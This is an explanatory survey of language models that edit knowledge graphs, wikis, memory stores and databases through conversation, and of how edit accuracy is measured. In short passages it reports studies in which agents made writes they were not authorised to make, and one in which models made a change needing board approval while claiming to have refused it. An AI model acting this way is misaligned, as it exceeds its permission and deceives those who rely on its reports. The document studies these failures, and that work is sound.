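# Language models that edit knowledge graphs and documents through conversation: accuracy, errors and human approval

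## What it means to edit a knowledge graph or document by conversation

Editing by conversation means changing stored information by telling a language model, in ordinary words, what should be different. The information may be in a document, such as a wiki page or a staff handbook, or in a knowledge graph. The model identifies the entries or passages the request concerns and writes commands to change them, and other software carries out the commands. The user does not need to fill in a form, use a database language or know how the information is organized.

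A knowledge graph stores facts as links between identified things. In its simplest form, each fact is a triple of a subject, a property and a value, such as "Lisbon lab – director – Ana Reis". The lab and Ana Reis are entities, things with their own identifiers in the graph. "Director" is a property, the named relation that links an entity to a value. The value can be another entity, as here, or plain data such as a number, a date or a web address.

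Wikidata, the public knowledge graph behind parts of Wikipedia, works this way. It held more than 123 million entities in October 2026, and anyone may edit it, even without an account. Each subject has an ID that begins with Q. Elvis Presley the singer is Q303, and the album *Elvis Presley* is Q610926. Both have the same label, so the name alone does not show which one a person means.

Many facts hold only for a time or under some condition, which a bare triple cannot record. Wikidata therefore lets editors attach qualifiers, which add information about the fact. A University of Edinburgh guide for new editors gives the example of Jane Belson, who was married to the writer Douglas Adams only for a certain period, so a statement of their marriage would be inaccurate without dates. Editors can also attach references to the sources that support a statement. These references are part of the statement's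 provenance, the record of who or what made an edit, when, and based on what source. The page's edit history provides the rest by listing accounts and times.

Provenance matters because people rely on what such a store contains. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, reserve the term "knowledge resource" for curated knowledge that humans can examine and verify, and they want each piece of it paired with its provenance. Knowledge in language models, they note, is mostly implicit and comes without formal guarantees. When a model edits a graph, its output therefore enters a store that people trust because they expect its contents to be explicit and verifiable.

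### An example

The following example is constructed. A research institute keeps a knowledge graph of its laboratories and staff. The graph records Ana Reis as director of the Lisbon lab since 2019. It also contains a second Ana, a chemist named Ana Lopes. In April 2026 a user types: "Marta Sousa took over from Ana in March." The right edit looks like this:

| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
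|---|---|---|
| Lisbon lab – director – Ana Reis | start 2019 | start 2019, end March 2026 |
| Lisbon lab – director – Marta Sousa | absent | start March 2026 |

A diff lists exactly what an edit adds and removes. This one adds an end date for Ana Reis and a new dated entry for Marta Sousa, as requested. Any other change to the graph would be unrequested. The entry for Reis stays because she did direct the lab from 2019 to March 2026, and somebody may want to look that up.

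The sentence omits the lab, the post, the year and Ana's surname, all of which a colleague at the institute would fill in without noticing. The model has to get them from the graph, the earlier conversation or the date. It also has to leave some details open, such as the day in March, because an entry for 1 March would include a day that nobody gave.

### From the sentence to the stored change

A language model by itself produces only text. To edit anything, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. For example, Professional Wiki, a company that sells wiki services, has a free server that connects AI assistants to Wikidata and to other wikis that run on Wikibase, the software behind Wikidata. *Use Wikidata and Wikibase with AI*, by De Dauw, describes the server's separate tools for searching for entities and properties, reading an entity, running a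 query, creating or changing an entity, and adding a single statement. An edit uses most of these tools.

The model first has to interpret the user's message and decide whether it asks for an edit at all. "Marta Sousa took over from Ana in March" is phrased as news but may be a request to update a record. In *OneEdit*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype for editing by natural language in which a separate component, the Interpreter, makes this decision. They trained a small language model, MiniCPM-2B, on everyday instructions that call for no edit and on edit requests that GPT-4 generated from ten handwritten examples. For "Change the President of the USA to Biden", the Interpreter outputs an edit command with the triple (USA, President, Biden). A question about the highest mountain in the USA goes to a larger model to answer.

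*Natural Language Interaction for Editing Visual Knowledge Graphs* (Shahriari, Ragan and Ruiz, 2025) distinguishes commands such as "rename X to Y" from remarks such as "it's not an X, it's a Y". People use both when they have the choice. Participants in the study corrected small graphs to match a picture by clicking, typing commands or writing freely, and gpt-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, interpreted the text. Natural language was significantly more effective than clicking. However, the larger graphs had only seven or eight nodes, so participants could see the whole graph and check every change at a glance, which nobody can do with Wikidata.

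The model must next identify the entities. A search for "Ana" returns Ana Reis and Ana Lopes, and reading the entry for the Lisbon lab shows which of them is its director. A search for "Marta Sousa" may return nothing, and the model must then create an entity for her. If she is already there as "M. Sousa" and the model misses it, the graph ends up with two records for one person. De Dauw warns of such duplicates and of assistants matching the wrong property. The model chooses the property after the entities. A graph may have "director", "manager" and "head of department", and only one of them fits how the institute has recorded its other laboratories.

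The model can add a fact, delete one, replace a value, or keep a fact and give it an end date. Choosing among these operations is harder than it looks, and the wrong choice can erase correct information. OneEdit's second component, the Controller, looks for a stored triple with the same subject and property but a different value. If it finds one, it replaces that triple with the new one; if the identical triple is already there, it does nothing. For "Marta Sousa took over from Ana", this procedure would leave the Lisbon lab with the right director but no record that Ana Reis ever held the post, since OneEdit's triples carry no dates. The procedure also assumes that each property has only one value. Wikidata lists both "physicist" and "chemist" as occupations of Marie Curie, and under the published procedure adding one of them would delete the other.

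Some relations have an inverse, as "wife" has "husband", and a graph that stores both can contradict itself if an edit changes only one. When a relation is reversible, OneEdit's Controller constructs the inverse triple and updates the two together. If the institute's graph also had the entry "Ana Reis – directs – Lisbon lab", a correct edit would have to change that entry too.

The model then writes the change in a form that the store accepts, such as SPARQL Update, the standard language for inserting and deleting triples in graphs stored in RDF format. The commit makes the change part of the stored content. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Update* (2026), a working draft of the standard, recommends that a request take either full effect or none. In the Lisbon lab example, a partial edit would leave the lab with two current directors or none. Before the commit, designers can add validation, which automatically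 tests whether the edit obeys formal rules, and an approval step, in which a person must accept the edit.

Finally, the model reports back, perhaps with "Done, Marta Sousa is now director." The model generates this sentence like any other. It can be true but incomplete, so a user who wants to know what happened to Ana's entry has to look at the diff.

### The same request on a document

Suppose the institute also has a handbook with this passage, again invented for illustration: "The Lisbon lab has twelve staff. Its director, Ana Reis, took up the post in 2019." The model can make the change by rewriting the whole file. This needs no special tool, but the model may alter other sentences as it reproduces them. Alternatively, the model can write a patch, which gives the old words and their replacement, and the harness makes the substitution. Text outside the patch stays as it was. A patch fails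 if the old words do not match the file exactly, and it may change the wrong passage if they occur twice.

Neither method helps with the content of the change. Swapping only the name would produce the false statement that Marta Sousa took up the post in 2019. In a graph, the start date is a qualifier on Ana's entry and stays with her, but in prose it is just the words after her name. The director's name may also appear elsewhere in a document, such as in a caption or on the contact page, with no identifier linking the mentions. Wikipedia had this problem before Wikidata existed, when its English and Italian articles on Rome and a list of Italian cities each gave a different population for the city.

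### "Knowledge editing" inside a model

Machine-learning researchers use "knowledge editing" to mean changing what a language model itself will answer, usually by altering its weights, the numbers set during training. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a fact edit as (s, r, o → o\*), where the subject s and the relation r stay the same and the object changes from o to o\*. It defines knowledge editing as a function K that takes a model f and a set of edits E and returns an edited model f\* = K(f, E). Editing by conversation instead changes the graph or document and leaves the model as it was.

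A knowledge graph and a model's weights behave very differently after an edit. If the United Kingdom's head of government is changed in a graph from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, a query for the spouse of the head of government follows the new link to Sunak and then to his wife, so one edit corrects the answer to every question that uses that link. Zhong and colleagues found that edited weights mostly lacked this property. After editing with a method named ROME, the model GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts when asked for them directly, but it answered only 7.4% of the questions that chain several facts together, down from 40.5% before the edits. GPT-J is a small, old model, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Whatever the model, though, a person can read a diff of a graph's facts but cannot tell from a list of altered weights which facts have changed.

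OneEdit's Editor component writes each change to both the knowledge graph and the weights of a model, and it keeps a copy of every weight change. When a fact changes again, the system subtracts the earlier weight change before making the new one, because repeated edits to the same fact otherwise leave traces of the old versions.

### Before language models, and now

People wanted to edit stored facts in plain language long before language models existed. *Natural Language Access to Data Bases* (Davidson and Kaplan, 1983) described PIQUE, a program that took update requests in English. In the paper's example, a company database links employees to departments and departments to managers. "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker" can mean moving Brown to Baker's department or putting Baker in charge of Brown's, which would also give two of Brown's colleagues a new manager. A user who has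 seen only a list of employees and managers doesn't know that the change involves departments. PIQUE generated the candidate changes and ranked them by how much else they would alter in the data the user had been discussing. It then carried one out, offered the user a choice, or explained why the request was impossible.

Fifteen years later Power, Scott and Evans (1998), in *What You See Is What You Meant*, gave up on free input. They held that computers could not decode it reliably except in controlled languages that experts in a subject find hard to learn. In their system the program wrote the text, and the user edited by clicking on phrases in it and choosing from menus. *Multilingual authoring using feedback texts*, by Power and Scott, shows how a user could correct a mistake. A user who wants "appointment" picks "meeting" by accident, the program immediately displays "Schedule the meeting",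 and the user cuts the phrase and chooses again. Power and Scott had not yet run formal usability trials. Still, unlike chat assistants by default, their program generated the confirming text from the knowledge base itself, so the user was reading what the knowledge base now contained.

With language models, users can again phrase their requests freely. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now connect to wikis through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Professional Wiki's *MCP Server for MediaWiki* lets an assistant create and delete pages, edit single sections and upload files on wikis that run MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia and many company wikis. The company's sample request is to create a vendor page for each row of a spreadsheet. The company reports more than 46,000 downloads, which shows interest but doesn't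 measure the number of users or edits.

In De Dauw's demonstration, the assistant looked up ten Belgian libraries in Wikidata and created entries for them in the company's demonstration wiki, along with entries for their towns where these were missing. After a second sentence from the user, it added each library's website to its entry. De Dauw recommends an ordinary script instead for thousands of items, and avoided editing Wikidata in the demonstration because that site's bot policy governs batch edits.

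Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that develops Wikidata, also has an MCP server. Saadé (2025) lists only functions for finding and reading data: searching, exploring properties, following relations and running queries. They are meant to keep models from making up identifiers and guessing wrongly at Wikidata's structure. Other developers offer tools that write to Wikidata. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists one called *srj-wikidata-mcp*, whose design prevents an assistant from writing a statement on its own.

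## What counts as a correct edit and how it is measured

"Accuracy", applied to an edit, runs together five questions. Did the edit do what the user asked? Did it leave everything else alone? Does the result obey the graph's formal rules? Is the new content true? And did the user and the model have the authority to make the change? An edit can pass any of these tests and fail another, as some invented responses to "Marta Sousa took over from Ana in March" show:

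| What the model does | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the requested changes and also deletes the chemist Ana Lopes | Does what the user asked | Leaves the rest alone |
| Enters "Marta Sousa" as plain text where the graph requires an entity | Leaves the rest alone | Obeys the formal rules |
| Adds Marta Sousa but gives Ana Reis no end date, in a graph that allows two directors | Obeys the formal rules | Does what the user asked |
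| Makes exactly the requested changes for a visitor who may only read the graph | True content | Authority |
| Makes exactly the requested changes for the personnel office, which had the month wrong | Authority | True content |

Authority is easy to overlook because the user did ask for something, but users can request changes they have no right to make, and a model can go beyond what the request permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle email, calendars and support tickets, measures the second problem. Each task has a set A of permitted writes. If W is the set of writes the model made, the unauthorised writes are W \ A, those in W but not in A. When a request is ambiguous, A is empty. For example, a model told to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit should ask which one and write nothing until the user clarifies. The same would apply to "Ana"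 if the Lisbon lab had two directors of that name.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised write. The ambiguous tasks inflate the 12.8% figure because they have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as a success. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write, which is better evidence that a model can complete a task and still make changes it wasn't authorised to make.

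People do not always agree on whether a model acted correctly. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague separately labelled 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a model serves airline or shop customers under a written policy and can change the company's database. They judged whether the model handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is complete. It was 0.69 on the task and 0.48 on whether to change the database. On the policy it was only 0.31, even after they had met to settle the criteria and judged again.

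### Precision and recall

Anyone who knows the right result can count how far an edit did what the user asked and how far it left the rest alone. Treat the graph as a set of triples. Let G be the graph before the edit, G\* the correct result and G′ the actual result. The requested changes D\* are the triples on which G and G\* differ, and the changes made D are the triples on which G and G′ differ. Additions and removals both count, so replacing a value makes two changes. A triple in both D and D\* has always changed in the right direction: if G contained it, both results lack it, and if G lacked it, both results contain it. Writing |D| for the number of triples in D,

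precision = |D ∩ D\*| / |D|

recall = |D ∩ D\*| / |D\*|

Precision is the share of the model's changes that the user requested. Recall is the share of the requested changes that the model made. An edit is exactly right when both equal 1.

Comparing whole graphs hardly distinguishes a flawed edit from no edit, and the difference shrinks as the graph grows. In a hypothetical graph of 10,000 triples, a request calls for four changes, and the model makes three of them and two that weren't requested. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. But only three triples are wrong, the one it missed and the two it should have left alone, so the whole graph is about 99.97% correct. A model that did nothing would leave four triples wrong and score 99.96%.

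Some requests call for no change, for example when the graph already records the new director. D\* is then empty, recall is undefined, and the edit is correct only if D is also empty. A benchmark with many such tasks inflates the score of a model that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. It passed tasks where the agent should refuse the customer's request, because an unchanged database counted as correct.

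The scores also depend on what counts as one item. Suppose the model gives Ana Reis her end date and adds Marta Sousa but omits Sousa's start date. If each qualifier counts separately, the model has made two of three requested changes and nothing else, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. If a fact and its qualifiers count as one item, Sousa's undated entry is a wrong addition, and precision falls to 0.67 as well. New entities also complicate scoring. The store gives Sousa a new identifier that will not match the one in the tester's answer, so the scorer has to pair up the new entities before comparing their triples.

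Precision and recall also do not reflect how much harm a wrong change does. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) grades unwanted database changes by severity and, where the tables contain prices, by dollar value.

Several benchmarks use only part of this scheme. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) counts a task as a success when the changes made include all the required ones (D\* ⊆ D). This requires full recall but ignores precision, so a model that made the four needed changes and fifty others would pass. *EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on updating Wikidata from Wikipedia passages, also reports only recall. Its answer key can't list every true fact, so a triple missing from the key may still be valid, which makes precision unreliable. This argument is weaker for edits by conversation, because a user's request is narrower than a passage of text. If the user asks for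 a new director and the model also adds Marta Sousa's birthplace, the addition is unrequested even if it is true, and it should lower the precision score.

### Commands, stored states, undo actions and judges

A tester can compare the text of the model's command with a reference command. This is easy but too strict, since two SPARQL Update requests can make the same edit while listing the triples in a different order. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence for queries in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. Two queries are syntactically equivalent if they have the same grammatical structure, apart from trivial differences such as spacing, and semantically equivalent if they give the same result on every possible database with the same layout. A tester wants to check semantic equivalence, but no general procedure can decide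 it.

Most testers therefore run the command and check what the store then contains. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) runs the model's commands and the reference commands on identical copies of a database. It ignores columns that record update times and computes a hash of each copy, a short code derived from the remaining contents. Matching hashes count as success. The method is quick and strict but gives no partial credit, so the model in the constructed case above would fail in the same way as one that emptied the graph. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business cases, follows the comparison with a list of the fields that differ, and also detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Calculating precision and recall requires such a list.

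Comparing stored states also avoids relying on the model's account of its work. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models made a change that required a board's approval but reported refusing it. A scorer that read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

Checking only the final state can miss errors, because it does not show notifications the model sent or rules it broke along the way. Rabinovich and colleagues, whom Im cites, found that 8 to 17% of the database-changing actions in tau2-bench's airline tasks violated the policy even though the final state was correct. The test data can also be too simple to expose an error. Zeng and colleagues describe a query that omits the condition "salary above 50,000" and passes because everyone in the test database earns more. Similarly, a command to end the term of every director called Ana works in a test graph with one such director,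 but in a graph with two it would also end the wrong director's term.

One run per task is also too few. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model Khurdi tested, made the forbidden change in 5 of 32 runs of the same task, so a tester who ran it once would have had an 84% chance of seeing no error.

Researchers can count undo actions without a reference answer, but a low count is weak evidence that a system is reliable, because people undo only the errors they notice and can also correct an error by typing another instruction. Shahriari and colleagues found that participants used undo commands in only 2.8% of the trials with natural language, and took this as a sign that their system was reliable. Their participants probably noticed most errors, since the graphs were tiny and the interface marked the latest change in red. In a graph of 10,000 triples, a low undo rate might only mean that users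 did not check the edits.

The remaining option is to have a language model read the record of the conversation and judge whether the edit succeeded. Im compared such a judge with other scorers on 2,160 tau2-bench conversations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025, served the customers, and GPT-4.1 mini was also the judge. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. The benchmark's own scoring compares database states and required actions with a reference. The judge agreed with that scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed.

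The human labels suggest that the judge was usually the one in error. In 53 of the 120 labelled conversations, the model had wrongly changed the database or wrongly left it unchanged. The benchmark's scoring marked 40 of these as failures. The judge caught between 6 and 9, depending on whether it had the policy and the full transcript. In 11 of the 53, the model made a change when it should have made none. A much newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6 of those 11. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. Im stresses that a simple rule, which only compares whether the task called for a write with whether one occurred, caught all 11 without using a model. This is largely because of how Im selected the 11 cases. Across all 53, the rule caught 24, still far more than the GPT-4.1 mini judge.

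Model judges can also be less consistent than Im's. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated one setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which relies on a model judge, and obtained scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. They attribute such instability partly to the judge generating new scoring criteria each time, whereas Im's judge had a fixed prompt.

### When several results are right

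Measures that rely on a reference assume that the tester knows G\*. But careful editors could reasonably produce different graphs from "Marta Sousa took over from Ana in March". One might end Ana Reis's term in March 2026 and another in February. One might add "director of the Lisbon lab" to Sousa's own entry, and another might record that link only in the lab's entry. A tester who accepts only one of these graphs will mark good edits as wrong and, when comparing models, will favor the one whose output happens to match the tester's choices.

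Audits show that benchmarks often score runs wrongly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. In OSWorld, which tests work on a desktop computer, 14.0% of the audited failures were valid solutions that the state checkers had missed. In WebArena, which tests work on websites, answer matching had rejected acceptable behaviour in 21.7% of the audited failures. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 tasks from four benchmarks and found 92 wrong verdicts (18.5%), including both passes for incomplete work and failures for correct work.

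A tester can list several acceptable results and score the edit against the closest one, or write checks that any acceptable result must pass, as *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does for databases. For the Lisbon lab, one check could confirm that Marta Sousa is the only current director, and another that Ana Reis was the director in 2022. Both checks could pass even if Ana Lopes had disappeared from the graph. The tester therefore also needs to check that every triple unrelated to the request is still there, which is easy to forget because the request doesn't mention those triples.

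A request that could mean several things should be scored differently from a request that can be carried out in several ways. If "Ana" could mean two people, accepting an edit for either one would reward a guess. Huo and colleagues deliberately put ambiguities into their tasks and pair each with a single clarification. A simulated user supplies it when the model asks, and the tester then knows what the request meant.

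Some criteria, such as whether the model explained its edit clearly, are hard to check exactly. Vaghasiya and colleagues use a model to judge these, but only after the checks on the stored state have passed, so the judge cannot overrule a failed check. They report that this method agreed with experts in 95.5% of cases on their own benchmark.

### Similarity scores

Testers often measure how similar the result is to the reference when requiring an exact match seems too strict. The score can depend heavily on the measure they choose. Zaporojets and colleagues used two measures to score the triples that GPT-5.1 extracted from passages that called for a new link between two known entities. A measure that counts only close matches gave 39.9%, and a more lenient one gave 77.3%. Neither figure measures how many triples could go into Wikidata unchanged, because the model did not supply identifiers.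 In a separate setup, GPT-5.1 received entries retrieved from the graph and had to name the exact entities and property. It recovered 12.7% of the required triples.

Documents have no triples to compare, so similarity matters even more for them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a separate scoring program for each of the 52 kinds of document in its benchmark, DELEGATE-52. The program for recipes extracts and compares the ingredients (40% of the score), steps (40%) and tips (20%). Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply.

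In an appendix, Laban and colleagues test whether generic measures could have replaced their purpose-built scoring programs. They compared each of 9,851 documents with its original after a model had edited it and then tried to restore it. The generic measures included the share of matching characters, the longest shared sequence of words, the closeness of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and a rating from 0 to 100 by GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rating came closest to the purpose-built score, with a rank correlation of 0.634. On the harder half of the sample, where the two documents differed in length by no more than about 20%, the correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring 0.474 gives 0.22, from which Laban and colleagues conclude that generic measures capture at most 25% of the variance in the purpose-built score. This limit applies only to the harder half. The same calculation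 on the full sample gives about 40%, but there truncated or empty documents can be detected by their length.

Character and word matching penalised harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious mistakes. The second error is more dangerous if the score is used to decide whether to trust an edit.

The comparison treats the purpose-built score as correct, but a low correlation alone cannot show which of the two measures is wrong. Laban and colleagues did check that removing parts of a document lowered its score in proportion, though they accept that their programs may miss some aspects of meaning. Someone also has to write and test such a program for every kind of document. A knowledge graph stores its facts as separate items, so a tester can compare them directly.

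## How accurately models carry out requested edits

No published figure appears to exist for how often a current model makes the right change to a knowledge graph when a user asks for it in conversation, although a tester can easily compare the graph's facts before and after an edit. The closest studies measure whether a system produced an output, how fast people worked, or how well models read a graph. The best evidence on how well models change stored data comes from relational databases and the memory stores of chat assistants.

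### Systems that write to graphs

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTiGraph*, describe a chat system for exploring and extending a knowledge graph. They report 95.12% accuracy in recognising what kind of request a user has made and a 90.45% success rate in "executing graph operations". A query counted as a success if the system produced a valid output for it, but the paper does not define "valid" any further. The second figure is also a poor measure of how accurately the system makes edits. The test used 3,500 queries, which language models wrote in the style of students' questions and people then checked. Six set tasks, such as judging whether two concepts are related or planning a path through a subject, had 500 queries each, and the other 500 queries were free-form. None of the six set tasks is an edit. Some of the free-form queries may have asked for changes to the graph, but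 the paper gives no separate score for additions, changes or deletions.

Both figures come from GPT-4o, the best of the five models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Without the system's separate steps for interpreting, planning and querying, GPT-4o scored 83.34% and 77.12%, so the steps helped. The other models, all now old, were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

The component that does write to the graph can only add to it. The paper defines its action as

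G ← G ∪ E_new, R_new

where G is the graph and E_new and R_new are the new entities and relationships. For "Marta Sousa took over from Ana in March", this rule would add Sousa as director of the Lisbon lab and leave Ana Reis in the post as well. OneEdit's rule has the opposite fault, since it would erase her entry.

Other work on building graphs from conversation has the same limit. Dasgupta, Spadea and Seneviratne, in *From “Strings” to “Things” for Personal Knowledge Graphs*, had Qwen and Gemma models read conversations about films and extract triples such as "user – likes – *Up*". Their program searches Wikidata for each film and inserts its identifier, or drops the triple if no match is good enough. It never removes triples already in the graph, so someone who stops liking a film could be recorded as both liking and disliking it. Dasgupta and colleagues say that current systems of this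 kind cannot update a graph as preferences change.

Shahriari and colleagues studied edits and found that participants worked faster in free text than by clicking. The analysis covers 76 computing students, each of whom corrected or built 24 small graphs by one method: clicking, typed commands or free text. Some graphs started empty, some had 20–30% of their content wrong, and some had 50–60% wrong. For each trial, the researchers divided the number of differences between the starting and final graphs by the time taken. On this measure, free text scored 2.31 standard deviations above clicking and 0.90 above typed commands. About half of what participants wrote in the free-text version was in the form of commands.

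The measure counts a wrong change the same as a right one. It also leaves out the model's response time, 2.43 seconds on average, although a real user has to wait. The researchers checked accuracy on four of the 24 trials, but only to exclude the eight participants who fell below 80%, and they report no accuracy for the three methods. Anyone whose instructions gpt-3.5-turbo often misread may well have been among those eight. The undo rate of 2.8%, which pools typed commands and free text, is not a substitute for an accuracy figure because it reflects only the errors that people noticed.

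### Reading a graph and writing to it

The largest test of language models on knowledge graphs is almost entirely about reading them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Related Tasks*, Meyer, Frey and colleagues (2025) used LLM-KG-Bench to run 41 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 26 tasks, producing about 45,000 dialogues. In 12 tasks, the model looks for something in a small graph, such as the person with the most incoming links. Another 11 concern SPARQL SELECT queries, which retrieve data but cannot change it. Some of these supply the graph's schema, which describes its classes and properties, but no task involves changing a schema.

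In the remaining three tasks, the model receives a graph file with a syntax error, such as a missing full stop, and must repair it while changing as few characters as possible. This is an edit of a kind, though the error lies in the punctuation and the facts should stay the same. The score is

0.1 × text similarity + 0.2 × valid syntax + 0.7 × F1

where F1 combines precision and recall, here calculated over all the triples in the file. Suppose a model restores the full stop in a file of 30 triples but loses one triple on the way. Recall falls to 29/30, F1 to 0.98, and the total score by only about 0.01. A person who relied on the missing fact would take a less relaxed view of it.

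Tests of reading still bear on editing, because a model usually has to find a fact before it can change it. Leaving dates aside, a SPARQL Update request to replace the Lisbon lab's director could look like this:

```
DELETE { :LisbonLab :director ?old }
INSERT { :LisbonLab :director :MartaSousa }
WHERE  { :LisbonLab :director ?old }
```

The WHERE line uses the same pattern as a SELECT query that looks up the current director. If the model writes ":manager" there and the graph has no such link, the pattern matches nothing, and the request completes without an error or any change. A pattern that is too broad makes the request change more than it should. A model therefore cannot write the update reliably unless it can write the query reliably.

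The 2025 evidence on how well models query knowledge graphs is discouraging. Meyer and colleagues note that the best entrants in the first international challenge on turning questions into SPARQL queries scored only about 0.5. They also cite an analysis by Diallo and colleagues that traced many failed queries to incorrect identifiers, often ones the model had made up. Tools that look up identifiers are now common and can prevent some of these failures. Even so, accurate querying would not show that a model chooses correctly between adding a new fact, replacing an old one and giving the old one an end date, since a query never requires that choice.

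There seems to be no published benchmark for SPARQL Update. *InteracSPARQL* (2025), which describes a system for refining queries, states that the human-labelled datasets contain only SELECT and ASK, which returns yes or no. There also appears to be no published test of the write commands in Cypher, the query language of Neo4j and some other graph databases. *PIPE-Cypher* (2026) lists half a dozen recent collections for testing whether models can generate Cypher. One of them, *CypherBench* (2024), consists of questions paired with the queries that answer them.

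### The memory stores of chat assistants

Some chat assistants keep a store of facts about each user. A separate memory system, itself built on a language model, extracts facts from the conversation, saves them as short entries and is supposed to revise them when something changes. The user may never ask for an edit, but someone who mentions a promotion expects the assistant to remember the new job title, much as the user at the research institute expects the graph to reflect the news about Marta Sousa.

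Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested whether these revisions happen. They generated long conversations for 20 fictional users and marked each point at which an old fact should give way to a new one. After each conversation, their program retrieved the ten most relevant entries from the store, and GPT-4o judged whether the update was correct, wrong or missing. *MemReader* later added results for its own models on the same data:

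| Memory system | Correct updates | Wrong updates | Missed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 5.20% | 0.55% | 94.25% |
| Supermemory | 16.37% | 1.15% | 82.47% |
| Mem0, graph version | 24.50% | 0.26% | 75.24% |
| Mem0 | 25.50% | 0.45% | 74.02% |
| Zep | 47.28% | 0.42% | 52.31% |
| MemOS | 62.11% | 0.42% | 37.48% |
| MemReader, best version | 94.55% | 0.32% | 5.12% |

Most failures in the first six rows were omissions. Chen and colleagues explain that the systems had often failed to save the original fact, which left nothing to update. They also warn that the low rate of wrong updates is not reassuring, since few cases reached the point where a wrong update was possible. The table shows this for Memobase, which attempted fewer than 6% of the updates and got roughly one in ten of those wrong. MemOS got fewer than one in a hundred of its attempted updates wrong.

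Storing the memories as a graph made no visible difference to Mem0. When the researchers lengthened the conversations to about a million tokens per user (a token is a word or part of one) by adding unrelated material, Mem0's rate of correct updates fell from 25.50% to 1.45%, while MemOS's held steady at 65.25%. Some of the researchers also built MemOS, so an independent test of the comparison would be useful.

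*MemReader* (2026) shows that further training can reduce the omissions. Its best version is a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained to decide whether to save a fact, wait for more detail, search the store first or ignore the remark. It missed only 5.12% of the updates.

However, the model has no tool for changing or deleting an entry, and *MemReader* lists memory editing and conflict detection as future work. Its score of 94.55% on updates therefore probably reflects whether the new fact was stored more than what happened to the old one. Other software may merge the entries afterwards. Answers to questions about the users did not improve along with the updates. They were correct in 56.99% of cases, against 67.23% for MemOS. *MemReader* suggests that retrieval and the model that writes the answers may be responsible, and keeping an old entry next to a new one could hinder both. Chen and colleagues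 count deletions as updates and do not score them separately, so neither paper shows how reliably a system deletes something when a user asks it to.

### Writes to relational databases

SQL, the language of relational databases, has three basic commands for changing the data in tables: INSERT adds rows, UPDATE changes values in existing rows, and DELETE removes rows. Most SQL benchmarks, like most SPARQL benchmarks, test only reading. DySQL-Bench, which Sun and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Text-to-SQL*, is an exception. In its reference solutions, 49.64% of the commands are UPDATEs, INSERTs and DELETEs make up a little over 10% each, and the rest are SELECTs, which read data.

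Each of the benchmark's 1,072 tasks is a conversation in which a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, plays the user by following a written instruction. In one task, the user wants to exchange a baseball bat they bought for a different bat, which requires changing the product and the costs in the sales record. The model under test receives the layout of the database and can ask questions, run SQL and see the results during a conversation of up to 30 turns. It passes if the final database matches the reference.

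GPT-4o passed 58.34% of the time, averaged over 13 databases. Sun and colleagues also calculated how often it would pass several times in a row. If a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the chance that k attempts picked at random all succeeded is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average over tasks is called pass^k. For GPT-4o, pass^5 was 23.81%. If every task had been equally hard, with a 58.34% chance of success each time, pass^5 would have been about 7%. GPT-4o therefore handled some tasks dependably and was erratic or hopeless on others. Unfortunately a user has no way of knowing beforehand which kind of task a request is.

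Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the highest average, about 67% on one attempt and 41% on five, calculated in the same way from the scores for each database. The same model also played the user, and talking to a copy of itself may have raised its scores.

The benchmark gives scores by database and by length of task but not by command, so it does not show whether models delete less reliably than they insert. Comparing databases does not show this either, because GPT-4o passed 30.19% of the tasks on one database and 77.42% on another, even though the two have similar shares of UPDATEs (56% and 62%).

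GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were less likely than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write SQL that failed to run, but they completed fewer tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is understanding what the user wants, planning over several turns and fitting the commands to the database, rather than writing valid SQL.

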